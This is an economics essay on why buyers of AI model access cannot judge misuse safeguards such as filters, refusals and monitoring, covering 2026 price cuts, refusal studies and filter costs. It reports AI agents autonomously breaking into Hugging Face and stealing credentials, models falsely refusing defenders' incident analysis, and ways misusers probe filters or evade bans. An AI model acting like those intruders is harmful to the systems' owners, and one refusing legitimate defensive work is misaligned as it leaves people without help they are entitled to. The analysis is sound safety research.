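# Price competition and AI misuse safeguards that buyers cannot see

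## Misuse safeguards and the market for model access

A misuse safeguard is any measure a company takes to stop people from using its AI model to harm others, such as by breaking into computer systems, building a biological weapon or running a fraud. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, spend money on these measures. Most of the people they protect have no part in the sale. When a software firm buys access to a model, for example, the safeguards may protect a hospital whose records a hacker would otherwise have locked. Customers can rarely tell how good the safeguards are. Economists have long studied markets in which sellers can lower a quality that buyers cannot check, and one of their worries is that falling prices give sellers a reason to do so. Prices for access to AI models fell steeply in 2026.

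### The main safeguards

Developers do refusal training while they are still building the model. They train it on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for declining such requests, until it tends to refuse similar ones by itself. The training must also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, or the model will refuse legitimate requests, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. When a model or its filter turns down a legitimate request, this is called a false refusal. The tendency to refuse is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so every copy of the model has it. It is unreliable, because users keep finding phrasings, called jailbreaks, that get around it.

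A filter is a separate program, usually a smaller AI model, that scores each request before the main model answers it, or each answer before the customer gets it, and blocks whatever scores above a set threshold. The provider can change a filter without retraining the main model. A stricter threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate use.

Identity and account checks screen customers rather than text. A provider may ask for a phone number and a payment card or, for sensitive uses, for official identification or proof that an organisation is what it claims to be. Without such checks, a banned user can easily open another account. Some people get through even with them. Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, described a video creator in Chengdu who used Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China, through a virtual private network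 and an intermediary who topped up his account. When Anthropic blocked his latest account, he moved to OpenAI's coding tool. He was breaking a regional rule and, as far as the article reports, harming nobody, but his case shows how quickly a blocked customer can move to a competitor.

Providers monitor usage for patterns that no single request would reveal, such as a user requesting the parts of an attack one at a time. Software flags the account, an employee may review it, and the provider warns the user or closes the account. Monitoring often detects misuse after it has happened, so it is useful partly because it can stop the next attempt.

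The last main safeguard is restricting who can use the strongest models. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. According to Gangwar's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026), Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all eligible users, while Mythos 5.2 lacks those safeguards and is limited to authorised organisations. In *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (2026), Vonk described the Mythos safeguards as looser rather than absent and noted that customers get access through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI has done something similar with GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship. According to tbreak, the launch version refuses the more advanced offensive hacking requests, and wider access for defenders is planned through a separate programme. Restriction also shuts out legitimate users. OpenAI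 limited early access to an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, under an arrangement with the US government, but objected that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, among others, and should not become the default.

### Who sells access

Providers, the companies that sell access to models, differ in how much control they have over these safeguards. A developer that keeps its model's parameters private and sells access directly, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, can use all of them.

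Other developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone can download and run these open-weight models. A host is a company that runs an open-weight model built by another developer and charges for its answers. The model comes with whatever refusal training the developer did, and the host can add its own filters, account checks and monitoring, or add nothing. Anyone with the parameters, including a host, can also retrain the model until it stops refusing. Some users run a model themselves instead of going through a host. Liu wrote of an entrepreneur in Los Angeles who put GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on a local server and used it for some of the work he had given to Claude. No provider can filter or monitor use of a model run this way.

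Resellers, including the large cloud companies, offer closed models under agreements with the developers. The cloud companies usually charge the same price as the developer. The price tracker *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026) showed OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft's Azure all charging the same basic rate for one OpenAI model in November. The reseller holds the customer's account and billing details, which the developer may never see, so checks and monitoring work only if the two companies agree on who does them.

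Finally, many firms build a product on top of a model, such as a coding assistant or a customer-service bot. Replit, a coding platform, builds on OpenAI's models. Such a firm can limit its product to a narrow task and monitor its own users. The model's developer may see just one large account for a product with thousands of users.

| Provider | Refusal training | Filters | Account checks, monitoring and bans | Restricted access |
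|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer selling its own closed model | Yes | Yes | Yes, for direct customers | Yes |
| Host of an open-weight model | Inherits it; can strengthen or remove it | Its own, if it chooses | Yes, if it chooses | On its own service only; the parameters stay public |
| Reseller of a closed model | Inherits it | Its own or the developer's, depending on the agreement | Yes, for its own customers | Within the developer's terms |
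| Firm building on a model | Inherits it; can add instructions | Its own, on top of the supplier's | Yes, for its own users | By limiting what the product does |

### Tokens, serving cost and markup

Software developers send requests to a model from their own programs through an application programming interface (API) and pay by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Providers list one price per million tokens of input, which the customer sends, and a higher price per million tokens of output, which the model writes. In November 2026, for example, GPT-6.2 Sol cost $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output. A request with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output therefore cost 0.9 cents (0.4 for input and 0.5 for output), and a million such requests cost $9,000.

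Suppose the computing power and electricity for those million requests cost $6,000 (an invented figure). That is the serving cost, and the remaining $3,000 is the markup. The provider has to use the markup to pay for everything that does not grow with each request, including training the next model and employing the people who investigate abuse.

If a competitor forces the price down by 20%, to $7,200, and the serving cost stays the same, the markup falls by 60%, to $1,200. If better software has also cut the serving cost by 20%, to $4,800, the markup falls by only 20%, to $2,400. An outsider who sees only the price cannot tell these cases apart, and the published cost figures are too coarse to help much. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (*Our latest work*), but that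 total covers more than answering customers' requests.

The two headline prices can also mislead, because providers charge a much lower rate for cache reads, which are input they have recently processed and stored. A coding agent, a program that works through a long task in many steps, resends the whole conversation at each step. Woolf (2026) estimates in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that cache reads make up 96 to 99% of the cost of such use. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it kept the headline prices at $10 and $50 but cut the cache rate from $1 to $0.25, which lowered the price for heavy users of coding agents by 70% or more.

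### The price cuts of 2026

Prices had been rising earlier in the year before they began to fall, first in China, according to Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026). DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75% in late May. In June, Tencent Cloud halved its price for MiniMax-M3, another company's model. An unnamed industry insider told the newspaper, which is Chinese state media, that DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of electricity alone, which would leave DeepSeek almost no markup.

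OpenAI made its largest cut on 30 July, lowering the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its small, fast model, from $1 for input and $6 for output to $0.20 and $1.20. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that this cut came three weeks after the model's launch, while price cuts often come months after. Amazon's cloud service passed on the same reduction that day, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026). Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 5 a month earlier at an introductory price of $2 and $10, and on 10 August it made that price permanent instead of raising it as planned.

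The two companies kept responding to each other's price changes into the autumn. The table shows the main changes, in dollars per million tokens of input and output. Where a new model replaced an old one, the earlier price is that of the old model.

| Date, 2026 | Model | Earlier price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 |
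| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $2 / $10 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 |

Woolf's timeline covers the steps up to September. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports the November cut to Fable's price. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the cut priced Anthropic's best model 20% below OpenAI's. The gap lasted eight days, until OpenAI made the matching cut reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

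OpenRouter is a marketplace where customers can reach hundreds of models from many providers through one account. *OpenRouter in November 2026* (overfeed.news, 2026) followed 374 paid models there and counted 252 price changes during the month, 129 down and 123 up. 83% of the models kept the same price throughout. A count of changes to existing listings misses much of the fall in what buyers pay, which comes from new models that do the same work for less.

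Over a longer period, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen steeply. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of work at Epoch AI, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question; less than 18 months later, Luna reached that score for 0.04 cents a question. By comparison, *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a 5- to 10-fold fall a year and cites earlier figures from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance.

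### Cheaper to run, or cheaper to sell?

OpenAI attributed the July price cuts to efficiency. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) describes better routing of requests, faster software and models that take fewer steps to finish a task. It gives figures for two of the gains, a 20% lower serving cost from rewritten low-level code and more than 15% better efficiency in generating tokens. Even if both applied in full to Luna and were independent of each other, they would lower its serving cost by about 30%, while its price fell by 80%. Savings that OpenAI did not quantify may account for the rest, but it is at least as likely that OpenAI gave up much of a large markup on Luna.

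OpenAI had good reason to cut Luna's price. Woolf reproduced a chart from the company's announcement that plots quality against cost per task, and observed that Luna would have lost to DeepSeek's V4 Pro at its old price. Anthropic faced similar pressure. GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 per million output tokens, Liu reported, compared with $10 for Sonnet 5, and eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter in the month to August were Chinese. Customers used the cheaper models in bulk but still spent more on American ones, paying the higher prices where they thought it mattered. Chinese models led on spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories.

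A programmer can try a rival model on the same code by changing one setting, and Woolf found little beyond impressions to tell the leading models apart. Roodman and Bye suggest that competition may help explain why, in their data, the cost of achieving a given score falls by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it but by only 32% a quarter two years later. The first company to reach a score can charge a premium briefly, until rivals catch up.

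*Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reports pressure on margins but also evidence that lower prices were increasing use enough to raise total spending on AI, so the price cuts do not mean that providers are running out of money. The cuts also came without any announced weakening of safeguards. OpenAI tightened its cybersecurity safeguards in the same release that made Astra 20% cheaper, and acknowledged that the change might hinder some legitimate security testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). It had earlier cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of its safety and alignment standards.

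But the seller made those decisions, and buyers had little part in them. Woolf judged that the cheaper models produced output of no lower quality, which users can see, but he did not discuss their safeguards. Buyers cannot infer safeguards from Anthropic's prices either, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 cost the same, although one has safeguards that the other lacks. If buyers compare models on price and capability, it is unclear what would pay for safeguards.

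## Why buyers do not pay for safeguards

Customers may be unwilling to pay more for better misuse safeguards because they cannot tell how good the safeguards are, because the safeguards protect other people, or because the safeguards interfere with the customers' own work. An accurate safety rating would help customers who want good safeguards but cannot recognise them. It would do little for customers who gain nothing from safeguards, and customers who are tired of refusals could use it to find a laxer provider.

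### Qualities that buyers cannot check

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson classified goods by when a buyer can learn their quality. Buyers can judge a search quality, such as the colour of a shirt, before they pay. They discover an experience quality, such as the taste of a wine, only by using the product. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which buyers cannot judge even after using the product. When a car runs again after a repair, for example, its owner still does not know whether it needed the new part.

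One product can have qualities of all three kinds. A customer can look up an AI model's price before buying it and will find out within days how well it writes code, but may use it for years without learning how well it resists a hacker.

George Akerlof's 1970 article on used cars is the best-known account of how hidden quality can damage a market. Suppose half the used cars for sale are worth $10,000 and half are worth $4,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will pay at most the average, $7,000. Owners of good cars will not sell at that price, so only bad cars remain, and once buyers realise this they will pay no more than $4,000.

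Akerlof's used-car buyers learn the quality of the car after they buy it. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) point out in *AI as a Credence Good* that users of an AI service may still be unsure of its quality after using it, which puts it closer to the credence goods Darby and Karni described. An AI provider can also loosen a filter the day after the customer signs the contract, whereas a used car's quality is fixed by the time of the sale.

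### When markets for credence goods work

Markets can cope with credence qualities under some conditions, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) worked out in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* using a model of expert services. In their example, the owner of a broken-down car does not know whether it needs a minor repair, such as more oil, or a major one, such as a new engine. A mechanic can find out, and can then cheat the owner by doing the minor repair when the car needs the major one (undertreatment), doing the major repair when the minor one would be enough (overtreatment), or doing the minor repair and charging for the major one (overcharging).

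Dulleck and Kerschbamer proved that every customer gets the right repair if three conditions hold. Customers must be alike in how likely they are to need the major repair and in what a working car is worth to them. They must have the repair done by the mechanic who diagnosed the fault. And the market must have either liability or verifiability. Liability means a mechanic cannot get away with a repair that leaves the car broken, for example because the owner pays only once it runs. Verifiability means a mechanic cannot charge for a major repair without doing one, for example because the owner can ask to see the old part.

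With verifiability alone, the mechanic stays honest because of how the garage sets its prices. Suppose the minor repair costs the garage $100 and the major one $400. If it charges $150 and $500, its markup is $50 on the minor repair and $100 on the major one, so it will do the major repair on every car. If it charges $200 and $450, it earns more on the minor repair, so it will do that one on every car and leave some still broken. At $150 and $450 the markups are equal, and the garage has no reason to recommend the wrong repair. Customers who know the garage's costs can work this out from its price list, so they will choose garages with equal markups, and competition will then push those markups towards zero. Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede that assuming customers know the costs is a very strong assumption.

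If the mechanic is liable but the owner cannot see the work, the mechanic has no reason to do an unnecessary major repair, because it costs more to do and brings in no more money. The owner may pay the price of a major repair for a minor one, but the car gets the repair it needs.

Later work casts some doubt on this result. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) modeled customers who differ in patience and in how burdensome they find shopping around, with sellers unable to tell them apart, and found that some fraud always survives. In a laboratory experiment with 936 participants, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2009) found that liability had a large effect and verifiability had very little.

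Customers of AI providers can verify very little about misuse safeguards. A provider that promises to filter every answer could switch to a cheaper filter, or check only one answer in ten, and the customer's bill and answers would look the same.

Liability to the customer does not help either. In the repair model, the car owner is satisfied when the mechanic does the right minor repair, the right major repair, or an unnecessary major repair. Only the fourth case, undertreatment, leaves the owner with a broken car and grounds for complaint. An AI provider's customer is satisfied in all four cases, because weak safeguards do not make that customer's own answers worse. A person harmed by misuse has no contract with the provider and may never learn that the attacker used an AI model. Whether that person can sue the provider is a separate legal question.

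Dulleck and Kerschbamer noted that every earlier model of credence goods had assumed either liability or verifiability. If neither held, the mechanic in their example could always do the cheap repair and charge for the expensive one.

### What a customer can see of four safeguards

Refusals are the safeguard most visible to customers, but customers see only the refusals of their own requests. Most customers are honest, so most of the refusals they see are mistakes. They learn from experience how often a model refuses legitimate requests, but almost nothing about how often it refuses attackers.

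A filter that silently checks answers leaves no trace when it lets one through. Customers notice it when it blocks something by mistake. For example, *EnigmaForge* (2026), a test built on puzzles hidden in stories, reports that a filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts. A firm that tests a model in the chat window and then buys API access could get weaker safeguards than those it tested. Lipphardt and colleagues (2026) found that major providers moderated their chat websites more strictly than their APIs and did not disclose the difference.

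Outsiders can measure some safeguards by testing models repeatedly. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that repeatedly tests what OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models refuse across more than 400 social issues. It detected policy changes that the companies had not announced. Few customers would run such tests, and refusals on social issues reveal little about whether a model would help with a cyberattack.

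Customers go through an identity check before they pay, so they can easily compare how much paperwork each provider demands. They cannot see whether anyone examines the documents, or whether a banned user could return the next day under another name. Honest customers see almost nothing of the monitoring after use unless the provider suspends one of them by mistake, so a provider could dismiss half the employees who review suspicious accounts without any customer noticing.

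| Safeguard | What an honest customer notices | What the customer cannot judge | Kind of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible refusal | Refusals of the customer's own requests | Whether the model refuses dangerous requests | Nuisance: experience. Protection: credence |
| Silent output filter | An occasional answer blocked by mistake | What the filter catches, and whether it is running at all | Nuisance: experience. Protection: credence |
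| Identity check at sign-up | The documents and time it takes | Whether the provider verifies documents and keeps banned users out | Nuisance: search. Protection: credence |
| Monitoring after use | Usually nothing | How much use the provider reviews, and how well | Credence |

Customers can see how most safeguards get in their way, but they cannot see how much misuse any safeguard prevents. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a theoretical model of when to release open-weight models, treats the share of casual misuse that safeguards deter and the friction they add to legitimate work as separate quantities. Customers can estimate the friction from their own use, but to estimate the deterrence, they would need to know what other people tried and failed to do.

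### Protection for strangers

In the textbook cases, poor quality harms the buyer, such as a patient or a car owner. Misuse of an AI model mostly harms people who are neither buyer nor seller, which economists call external harm.

Suppose every provider's safeguards had an accurate public score that everyone understood and trusted. A firm spends $9,000 a year on a model from a provider that scores 40. A provider that scores 90 sells an equally capable model for $9,090. The firm may well worry about criminals who use the first provider's model, but switching would not protect it, because those criminals can attack the firm whichever provider it buys from.

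Invented figures show how little a customer would gain by paying for the stricter provider. The provider has 100,000 such customers, so the extra $90 from each raises $9 million a year, which pays for safeguards that prevent $60 million of harm. Each customer's $90 therefore prevents $600 of harm, which is an excellent bargain for society. But if a million firms share the benefit equally, the customer's own share is 0.06 cents. A firm that cares only about its own costs will keep the $90 and hope that others pay. Fraudsters could also read the scores, and would choose the provider that scored 40.

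Zhang and colleagues' model can express the same point in an equation. They studied reliability, a hidden quality that benefits the buyer. One of two providers sells a more reliable but slower model and has its reliability certified, but only a fraction λ of users understand the certificate. On average, users see the reliable model as better by

Δ = λv − ℓ,

where v is what fewer errors are worth to a user and ℓ is the nuisance of waiting. If both providers charge the same price, the reliable one gets a share of 1/2 + Δ/(2t) of the customers, where t measures how strongly users prefer one provider for unrelated reasons, such as a familiar interface.

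Suppose v = $10, ℓ = $2 and t = $10. If 30% of users understand the certificate, Δ is $1 and the reliable provider gets 55% of customers. If everyone understands it, Δ is $8 and the provider's share rises to 90%, so it benefits greatly from better information. Now suppose the certificate covers misuse safeguards instead, and ℓ represents the burden of false refusals and identity checks. The value to the user, v, falls to almost nothing, so Δ is about −$2 and the careful provider gets about 40% of customers, however many of them understand the certificate.

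Safeguards against data leaks are different because v can be large. A law firm that sends clients' documents to a provider, for example, would suffer badly from a leak. The firm cannot inspect the provider's storage, so these safeguards are also a credence quality, but it has good reason to ask questions, demand certificates and pay more for reassurance.

Some safeguards protect both the buyer and other people. If a thief steals a customer's API key, the password that a program uses to reach the model, monitoring may stop the thief before they run up a large bill for the customer or attack anyone else. A company that puts a chatbot on its website wants a filter on the answers because they appear under its name. Buyers may therefore pay for safeguards like these, but they have much less reason to pay for the ones that stop another customer from attacking a hospital or building a weapon.

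Providers pay for some safeguards even though buyers do not. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The report also notes that most efforts to manage such risks were still voluntary.

Some buyers care about strangers. Shoppers pay more for fair-trade coffee, although they cannot check how much the farmer earned and would gain nothing if they could. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Credence attributes* separates such claims about public goods from claims such as "free of antibiotics", which shoppers care about for their own health. In the invented example, a customer who gave strangers' losses 15% of the weight of its own would find the $90 worth paying, because it prevents $600 of harm.

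A little altruism among customers could do much to support safeguards, provided they believe their money buys protection. While coffee drinkers can suppose that each bag they buy sends a little more money to a farmer, customers of a careful AI provider have to believe that the provider would otherwise cut its safeguards and that the people it blocks will not just go to another provider. A purchasing manager may also find it hard to justify spending the company's money on that belief.

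People do not always buy a safety feature, even when they can see it and would benefit from it. In the mid-1950s Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option, and reportedly only 2% of its buyers took them. After the law required manufacturers to fit belts, it took decades before most Americans wore them. The Ford figure covers one option from one carmaker, at a time when few drivers had ever worn a belt, and many parents now pay extra for safer cars and child seats. Still, seat belts sold poorly even though buyers could see them and were the ones protected, and misuse safeguards have neither advantage.

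### How users react to refusals

A refusal stops the customer from getting an answer, whereas a seat belt is at worst uncomfortable and still lets the driver get where he wants to go. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) measured how much users dislike refusals, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand, trained a classifier on them to recognise refusals, and applied it to nearly 50,000 comparisons.

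Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, with most of the rest split between losses and ties. Refusals on ethical or safety grounds won 8% overall and only 4% against ordinary answers. Refusals in which the model said it was unable to help, for example because it lacked current data, won 16%.

Many of the ethical refusals were probably mistakes. OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags harmful text, did not flag 70% of the prompts that led to them, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 11% of the time when the tool had flagged the prompt and 7% when it had not. When the request involved illegal activity, they won 15% of the time but still lost more than twice as often as they won.

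Chatbot Arena voters are volunteers, and the models in this data date from before 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for paying customers today. The votes also come only from the people who asked the questions, which leaves out anyone else a refusal might have protected.

Voting takes no effort, so votes may not show whether refused users actually leave. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used two large public collections of chat logs to estimate how a refusal changes the probability that the user sends another message. Models generate text with some randomness, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, partly by chance. Kireyev compared such cases because people who make risky requests may behave differently in other ways, which would make a simple comparison of refused and answered users misleading.

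He obtained precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued the conversation by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. He found no clear effect in the other six. The figures do not show how many customers a provider loses, because the models are older and a user who gives up on one conversation may return the next day.

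Users who are refused can also take the same request to another model. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used votes from the same website, by then called LMArena, to estimate how refusals affect which model users choose. Closed models gave better answers and held larger market shares but refused more often, which allowed weaker open-source models to compete for risky requests.

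Users' dislike of refusals depends partly on how the model refuses. Pasch found that longer refusals and those that engaged with the user's request did better. In the 480-participant experiment reported in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), giving general information without the dangerous details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. A provider can therefore win back some goodwill by writing better refusals, without helping anyone do harm.

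But explanations help only to a degree. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) tested replies in which a model said it could not answer, rather than refusals on safety grounds. When such replies were rare, an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Across the experiment, users were still more satisfied with answers the model had made up than with honest statements that it could not answer.

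People may still support safeguards in principle. Participants in *Let Them Down Easy!* also described what they thought chatbots should refuse, including requests that promote illegal activity or cause physical harm. People can consistently want a model to refuse others' dangerous requests and resent it when the model refuses their own. Customers who resent a refusal can switch providers, but they have no comparable way to pay for a model to refuse other people's requests.

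### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a false refusal affected Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and datasets, during a security emergency. Between 9 and 13 July, AI agents broke into part of the company's systems, stole credentials and moved from one group of machines to another. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how staff then used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the intruders had done.

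The staff first tried commercial models through APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and they refused a large part of the work. The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

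The intruders turned out to be OpenAI's models. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability and, in a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*, said it had reduced their refusals for the test. The attack therefore provides little evidence about how well the safeguards on commercially available models stop criminals. It does show how much a false refusal can harm an honest customer, and how easily that customer can switch to another model.

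Hugging Face also saw an advantage in the replacement, because it did not have to send the attack data or the stolen credentials outside its own systems. It advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Companies that do this will depend less on a commercial provider in an emergency. Hugging Face added that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. This is reasonable, because a filter that blocks attack commands from a defender may also block them from an attacker.

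Other defenders had similar trouble. The Batch newsletter's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* mentions that its writer's team was recently among them. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, the head of security at Noma Security, argued that the safeguards themselves were less of a problem than the lack of a way for verified defenders to get past them. She said no leading provider offered one. Anthropic's verification programme for cybersecurity customers now does, although a company that discovers a break-in on a Sunday night may not have time to apply.

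### What misusers learn by trying

People who want to misuse a model may know more about its safeguards than honest customers do, because they send harmful requests and see at once which ones get through. For them, the strength of refusal training or a filter is an experience quality (one that buyers learn about through use).

A misuser can usually tell a strong filter from a weak one in ten attempts. Suppose one provider's filter blocks 95% of a certain kind of harmful request, another's blocks 50%, and each attempt is independent. If the misuser sends ten such requests to each, the stronger filter has a 60% chance of blocking them all, while the weaker one has about a 0.1% chance. An honest customer who never sends such a request could use both services for years and learn nothing about the difference. To run the same test, the customer would have to ask for help with a crime ten times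 and risk losing the account.

Kireyev found weak evidence of this persistence. In one set of conversations with GPT-3.5, users seemed slightly more likely to continue after a refusal, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the opposite. He attributed the pattern to users who retried the refused request. Many of them may have wanted only a rude story, but people with worse intentions can also learn by retrying.

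Misusers cannot see every safeguard either. They cannot see monitoring until the provider closes their account, and even then they may not know what gave them away. They also learn only about safeguards against the kind of request they send, so a fraudster finds out little about safeguards against biological weapons. But when a provider loosens a filter, the people it used to stop may discover the change within days. Honest customers will notice only that the model refuses fewer of their own requests, and most will think it has improved.

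## What safeguards cost and which parts can be cut unseen

Safeguards create three kinds of cost, which together make up a provider's safety overhead. Testing, specialist staff and building filters are fixed costs, which a provider pays however little it sells. Other costs grow with use, because filters have to read every request and people have to review some of what the filters and monitoring software flag. The third kind is lost sales, such as the work that Hugging Face took to an open-weight model after commercial models refused it.

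### What Anthropic's filters cost

Anthropic has published detailed figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters are based on a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to let through (college chemistry homework, for example) and what to block. An AI model writes many example conversations that follow or break the rules, and Anthropic trains smaller models on them to tell the two apart.

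Testing was one of the fixed costs. For the prototype described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic invited 405 people to try to bypass the filters and offered up to $15,000 per successful report. It paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or about $20 an hour, far less than security specialists usually charge. Anthropic's own staff probably cost much more than the testers, since the paper on the next version has 29 authors, all employees.

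The prototype also showed how large the lost sales could be. Its designers set it to catch as much as possible, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. Anthropic then added many more harmless examples to the training data and adjusted the thresholds. A new version covering chemical weapons raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more of the 5,000 conversations Anthropic sampled. In automated tests it stopped 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without filters.

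That version still added 23.7% to the computing needed to serve the model. Its two filters were smaller than the model, but one had to process every request and the other every answer. A provider that spends $6,000 on computing per million requests would spend about $1,420 more.

### How the 2026 version became cheaper

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first merged the two filters into one that reads the request and the answer together, because an answer that looks harmless by itself may look dangerous next to the request. The merged filter caught more but needed 50% more computing than the earlier pair.

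They then put a cheaper filter in front of it. This filter costs about a third as much to run, checks every conversation, and passes on the roughly 10% that look suspicious. If running the costly filter on everything would cost $100, the two-step system costs $43, with $33 for the cheap filter and $10 for the costly one. The cheap filter's false alarms are tolerable because a chemistry student whom it wrongly flags gets a second check instead of a refusal. With a newer, more efficient model as the costly filter, the system needed 5.4 times less computing than the merged filter did.

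Finally, they replaced the cheap filter with a probe. While a model works on an answer, it produces long lists of numbers that are normally discarded. A probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to score how dangerous the conversation looks. Because the main model has already produced the numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. For one mid-sized open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate filter. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so the $43 in the example falls to about $5.50.

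| System | Computing needed (earlier pair of filters = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million test attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of filters | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Merged filter | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then costly filter | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then costly filter | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness, so the lowest rate in the table is based on a single case. The refusal rate comes from a month of running the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add about 1% to computing if it guarded Claude Opus 4.0.

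The new design itself accounts for only a small part of the fall in false refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop. The two figures come from different measurements, and when the researchers measured the earlier pair of filters on production traffic, they got 0.073%. The saving in computing is much better established.

The 1% figure also covers only one family of dangers. Few customers discuss nerve agents, so few conversations need the costly second reading. A filter against hacking would have to sort through ordinary programming work, much of which resembles hacking. If it had to send 40% of a coding service's traffic for a second reading, rather than 5.5%, the total cost of those readings would be about seven times as high.

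Human review can cost more than the filter. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a million requests produce 500 refusals. If a reviewer who earns $40 an hour spends five minutes on each, the reviews cost about $1,670. A filter that adds 1% to a $6,000 computing bill costs $60. A provider therefore has a strong reason to review only some of the refusals.

### Reusing the model's own work

The probe grew out of 2025 experiments by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They compared separate filters of several sizes with two ways of reusing the main model's computation. One was a probe, and the other was a copy of the model's last layer, retrained to recognise requests about biological weapons. A model processes text through many layers in turn, so the copy could reuse the earlier layers' computation.

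The retrained layer added about 4% to computing and did about as well as a separate filter that added 25%. The probe added about 0.1% and did about as well as a filter 2% of the model's size. The computing figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the real design of its models secret.

The researchers also gave a formula for the cost of putting a cheap check before an expensive one:

total cost = cost of the first check + *f* × cost of the second check,

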